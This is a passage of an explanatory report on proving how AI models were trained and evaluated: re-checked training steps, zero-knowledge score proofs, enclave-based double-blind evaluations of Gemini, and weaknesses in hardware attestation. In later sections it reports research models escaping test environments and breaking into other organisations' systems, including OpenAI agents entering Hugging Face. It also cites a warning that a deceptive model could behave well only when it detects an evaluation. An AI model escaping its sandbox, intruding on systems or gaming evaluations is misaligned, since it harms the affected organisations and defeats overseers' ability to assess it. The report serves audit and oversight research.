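Their timings are also unclear. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 biomedical questions and generated the proofs on a laptop. They report times of 0.84, 1.13 and 1.45 seconds for 8, 16 and 32 layers of the model, and the same three times for one, two and three datasets with 8 layers. At least one set is probably a mistake. In a comparison with other systems, they report 122 seconds.

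### Repeating a sample of training steps

Liu and Sharma build on the idea behind Shavit's scheme for AI chips, but the trainer's own machines repeat the steps, so the verifier doesn't need a computing cluster. A checking program runs alongside the training. For each step, it records fingerprints of the weights before and after, the state of the training algorithm and the batch of data. After recording these, it uses a hash of the record to decide whether to repeat the step, which it does about 1% of the time. As in Shavit's scheme, a trainer who falsifies one step will usually escape detection, but one who falsifies hundreds will probably be caught. Abandoning a run that is going badly counts as a failure, so the trainer can't keep trying.

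Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program first multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower random matrix and hashes the smaller result. A trainer could alter the weights without changing this result only by altering a great many of them at once, so comparing even one randomly chosen weight when a step is repeated would probably reveal the change. Liu and Sharma attacked their own fingerprint by optimising altered versions of a 100-million-parameter model against it, and the system detected all the altered models they report.

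The program records the data by hashing every overlapping stretch of text of a fixed length. Anyone can then check whether a document was in the training data by hashing it in the same way and searching the record. If the record is complete and nothing matches, the trainer didn't use that text. This improves on statistical tests, which look for signs that a model was trained on a document but usually can't show that it wasn't. But the search finds only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrase or a translation.

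It also works best when the data are not secret. Liu and Sharma offer the full set of checks only where the developer discloses its training data and procedure. Where only the finished weights are public, they claim protection against undeclared additions to the training data, such as benchmark questions, but not against a developer who falsely claims to have left something out. Anyone with the record can also test guesses about what the data contain, which a hospital might not want to allow.

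The least certain part is the checking program, which runs on the trainer's own machine. The formal security argument relies on a virtual machine that produces zero-knowledge proofs of its own computations. For speed, the prototype instead uses a program with deliberately scrambled code, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot reverse-engineer or imitate it. A trainer who did either could sign a false record.

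### Proving a score instead of an origin

zkLLMPoT tests a finished model, despite the phrase "proof of training" in its full title. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts a text, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test passages only after this commitment, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer then runs the model and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produce the stated score.

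Like an attestable audit, this verifies both the input (the model) and the output (the score), but the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. The disadvantage is that the developer sees the test passages, which an enclave would have kept hidden, so the auditor can't safely reuse them on a later model.

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, using a 512-token text and one Nvidia A100 GPU. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. They calculated the proving times by adding up separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, with some values interpolated, rather than by timing a complete proof for a real model. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer does this only once per model.

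If each question needed one such proof, a 500-question test like the MMLU test in *Attestable Audits* would take about six to eight hours for a model less than a fifth the size of Llama-3.1-8B. The proof also applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so an auditor would again have to check whether the copy behaves like the original.

Such a proof can provide a clue about a model's provenance, but Liang and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. A model that predicts a document unusually well may have trained on it, or the document may be easy to predict for other reasons. A poor prediction doesn't prove that the developer left the document out of the training data.

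## What trials between organisations have shown

The researchers who built these prototypes chose the models and data themselves, so they never had to persuade a company's lawyers and security staff to risk a real secret. OpenMined has organised trials between organisations that have secrets to protect. A pilot in 2024 used public stand-ins for those secrets, and evaluations in 2026 used one of Google's commercial models.

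### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) on a test in which neither side would have to see the other's assets. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, each side put its asset on its own server, along with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions and submitted it with rules on how it could use the real assets. Both sides read and approved the code. Their servers then sent the real assets, encrypted, to an enclave with an Nvidia H100 chip on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

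With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the assets, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. They also had to look at a lot of technical detail, and asked for a simpler sign that everything was in order, like the padlock in a browser.

The two organisations reached an agreement in half an hour, but they had nothing secret to argue about. Anthropic didn't need to hide the model's architecture, because GPT-2's is public. The pilot also didn't seriously test input verification, since anyone who doubted that the model was GPT-2 could have downloaded a copy and compared the hashes.

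### The 2026 evaluations of Gemini

Outside evaluators usually send their questions to a commercial model over the internet, so the model's owner can read them and might later train on them. The owner can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator cannot check. The owner could instead give the evaluator the weights, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which a developer gave outsiders an unencrypted copy of a frontier model to protect a benchmark. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the general problem one of "mutual privacy".

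In the summer of 2026 two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model that runs on a single chip. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. These came from a reserve that no model had processed and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the replies.

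Here two users of the same machine needed protection from each other, whereas enclaves normally protect one customer from the company that runs the cloud. Trask, Messing and colleagues start from an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires can agree on a short open-source program that takes both balances, announces who has more and deletes everything. Each checks the enclave's attestation to confirm that it is running that program, then sends in a balance.

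An AI evaluation is harder because the program contains secrets. Google wants to hide parts of the code that runs Gemini, and an evaluator may want to hide how it grades the answers. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose that each side redact the secret parts of its code, while a tool checks that the redacted code calls only functions on an approved list. The approved functions are basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send anything over a network. An evaluator can then approve code it cannot read, knowing that the code cannot send the evaluation questions to Google.

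The party that starts and pays for the enclave can switch it off but has no other privilege. Each side checks the attestation, uploads its asset and code, and reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved, and sends the result to whichever party they agreed on. In its evaluation, AVERI encrypted the questions and decrypted the replies, which its staff graded.

### Who vouched for the software

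The attestation is a signed report that lists a hash for every layer of the software, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. In the full design, every layer above the chip maker's firmware comes from public source code, so anyone can rebuild it and compare the hashes. Each participant checks the report independently.

The evaluation of Gemini departed from this design in several places.

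| | Design | Evaluation of Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash | Google publishes the source code and expected hashes, but outsiders cannot reproduce a build because it uses private signing keys |
| Attestation report | Each side verifies the chip's signature for itself | Google's services signed and verified the report |
| Hidden code | Calls only functions on the approved list | AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code or confine it to the list |

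AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. Rewriting Gemini to run entirely on open-source components would have been too much work for this project.

The design assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker will not collude against a user. That assumption is reasonable when the cloud company has no stake in the result, but here Google owned the model, wrote the hidden code, ran the cloud and vouched for the software. An evaluator who worried that Google might read its questions therefore depended on Google for much of the evidence that Google could not read them. Google took a smaller risk, since its weights never left its own cloud.

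Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. There is no sign that Google saw them, and the enclave protects against accidents by keeping the prompts out of ordinary logs, from which they might end up in training data. It protects less well against deliberate cheating by Google than the announcement suggests. *Double Blind Evals* has thirty authors, all of whom work for organisations that took part, fifteen of them at Google, and it reports no attempt by outsiders to break the system.

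According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a small amount of quantitative data. Nobody published a safety score. AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts free use of AI models from Google DeepMind and several other developers.

Trask, Messing and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, but the figure comes from Nvidia's 2023 measurements, not their own trial. As in 2024, the human work took longer than the computing, and the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review. The largest models would also need many connected chips, which the team plans to try next. The 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could leak information about a model.

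Google's security, legal and engineering staff agreed to put a real commercial model into such a system, and two evaluators trusted it with questions they wanted to keep private. This is the main result, and laboratory testing could not have shown it.

### Whether the tested model was the public one

Trask, Messing and colleagues do not say whether anyone checked that the weights in the enclave were the ones behind the public Gemini service. They describe hashes of the software, but no hash of the weights and no published commitment that an evaluator could compare with one. The weights entered the enclave at startup, and Google's own server program ran them. Google could have supplied a more cautious version of the model without AVERI noticing. It had little reason to, since the model had been generally available for about a year and no public score was at stake.

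Hidden code could have the same effect as different weights. The approved list stops such code from leaking an evaluator's questions, but a program made only of harmless arithmetic could still contain a safety filter that the public product lacks. The redactions that protect Google's trade secrets make it harder for an evaluator to know what it is testing.

AVERI could not have sent the same questions to the public service to check that it ran the audited model, because Google would then have been able to read them. It could have compared the two models on questions that were no longer secret, but a developer could prepare a special model for the audit that agreed with the public one on those questions. The signed chain in *Attestable Audits* would be a better check, because the enclave that serves customers hashes the weights again. For this to work, Google would have to run its public service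 in enclaves too, or let someone inspect it in another way.

Google also had to trust that the questions came from the AILuminate reserve, because it could not see them. A less scrupulous evaluator might have sent questions designed to extract details of how Google trained the model. MLCommons could easily prevent this by signing its reserve questions and having the enclave check the signatures before the test. Trask, Messing and colleagues do not describe such a step. Google relied on the reputations of AVERI and MLCommons, much as OpenMined's imaginary customers rely on well-known hospitals.

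The grading also took place outside the enclave, so there was no signed link between the replies and any score. If AVERI had published a score, readers would have had to trust its staff to have marked the replies fairly.

The paper speculates that attestation could eventually help test highly capable models for skills such as hacking. If a model altered its own weights or its sandbox, the hash would no longer match the attested one, and the enclave would halt. This would require the enclave to hash the weights and keep hashing them throughout the test, whereas the system the paper describes hashes each layer of software as it loads.

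### Access and evidence

Several AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure the results are useful. The title's distinction fits the Gemini evaluations well, because Google gave access but the public received neither a score nor proof of which model had produced it.

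Evaluators need access to produce evidence, and they often have too little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that limited access, limited information and short deadlines can make evaluations less rigorous. Keeping the test questions secret also improves the evidence. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a 2024 study that they read as strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into roughly half of the 31 models tested.

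However, the model has to process the questions, and it may detect that they are a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could then behave well during the evaluation and differently in public use. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. AVERI sent questions and read replies, which would not expose such a model. An enclave could in principle run code that examines a model's internals without releasing the weights, which would be a more valuable use of the enclave.

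How much evidence outside researchers can get also depends on who sets the terms of their access. MINT Research describes a review from August 2026, in which three outside researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board the agents had shared. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. Even signed transcripts would not have proved that OpenAI had handed over all the relevant ones.

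In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz makes a more basic complaint. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that research models escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but says that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it. Input verification would not help here, because an evaluator cannot ask for a record that only the company knows exists.

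Knowing which model an auditor tested will matter more once companies have to publish results. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. Unlike Google in 2026, a developer facing a bad summary would have a motive to submit a specially prepared model.

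NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (March 2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They will study how to evaluate AI systems rigorously while keeping data, models or benchmarks confidential, and the work will inform voluntary standards and best practices. Those standards might eventually cover proof that a tested model is the one on sale, but the announcement doesn't require such proof, and the research has no results yet.

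### Trust in the hardware

An evaluator who relies on an enclave needs the chip's signing key to stay secret and the evaluator's data to reach the right machine. In October 2025 researchers with physical access to servers showed they could forge attestations. In July 2026 researchers found that attackers could silently divert attested connections to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

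A physical attack is fairly unlikely when a hospital rents space on a large cloud, because an outsider would have to get into the data centre, and the cloud company would lose customers if its own staff carried out the attack. The risk is greater when the prover owns the machine. The party with the most to gain from a false attestation then has the hardware in its own building, with plenty of time and perhaps nobody watching. It could produce a signed statement that the agreed model or dataset was in the enclave while using another one. A developer proving what data it trained on would be in this position, as would a government proving what its chips were doing. The Gemini evaluations came close to it, since Google supplied both the model and the servers.

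Chip makers reply that their guarantees exclude physical attacks. That exclusion is reasonable for a product that protects cloud customers, but it leaves a verifier exposed to those attacks when the prover owns the machine.

Some designers would put the machines in tamper-evident enclosures, which show damage if anyone opens them. This could work well for a few machines reserved for audits, which inspectors could seal and revisit. In a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, inspectors could check only a sample, as in Shavit's scheme. They would also learn of a break-in only after it happened, which might be soon enough to reject a false claim about training data but too late to keep an evaluator's questions secret.

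Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several vendors' hardware. This helps more against a flaw in one vendor's chips than against an owner who can take every machine apart. The hardware used in trials so far has varied little. The 2024 pilot used AMD's processor technology and AVERI's evaluation used Intel's, but both relied on Nvidia's H100.

For audits, a simpler precaution is to run the enclave in a data centre that belongs to neither party, as the 2024 pilot did on Microsoft's cloud. An evaluator would then no longer have to trust the model's owner not to tamper with the machine. But the owner would have to send its weights to a third party, possibly a competitor, and the forgeries of October 2025 give it a good reason to refuse.
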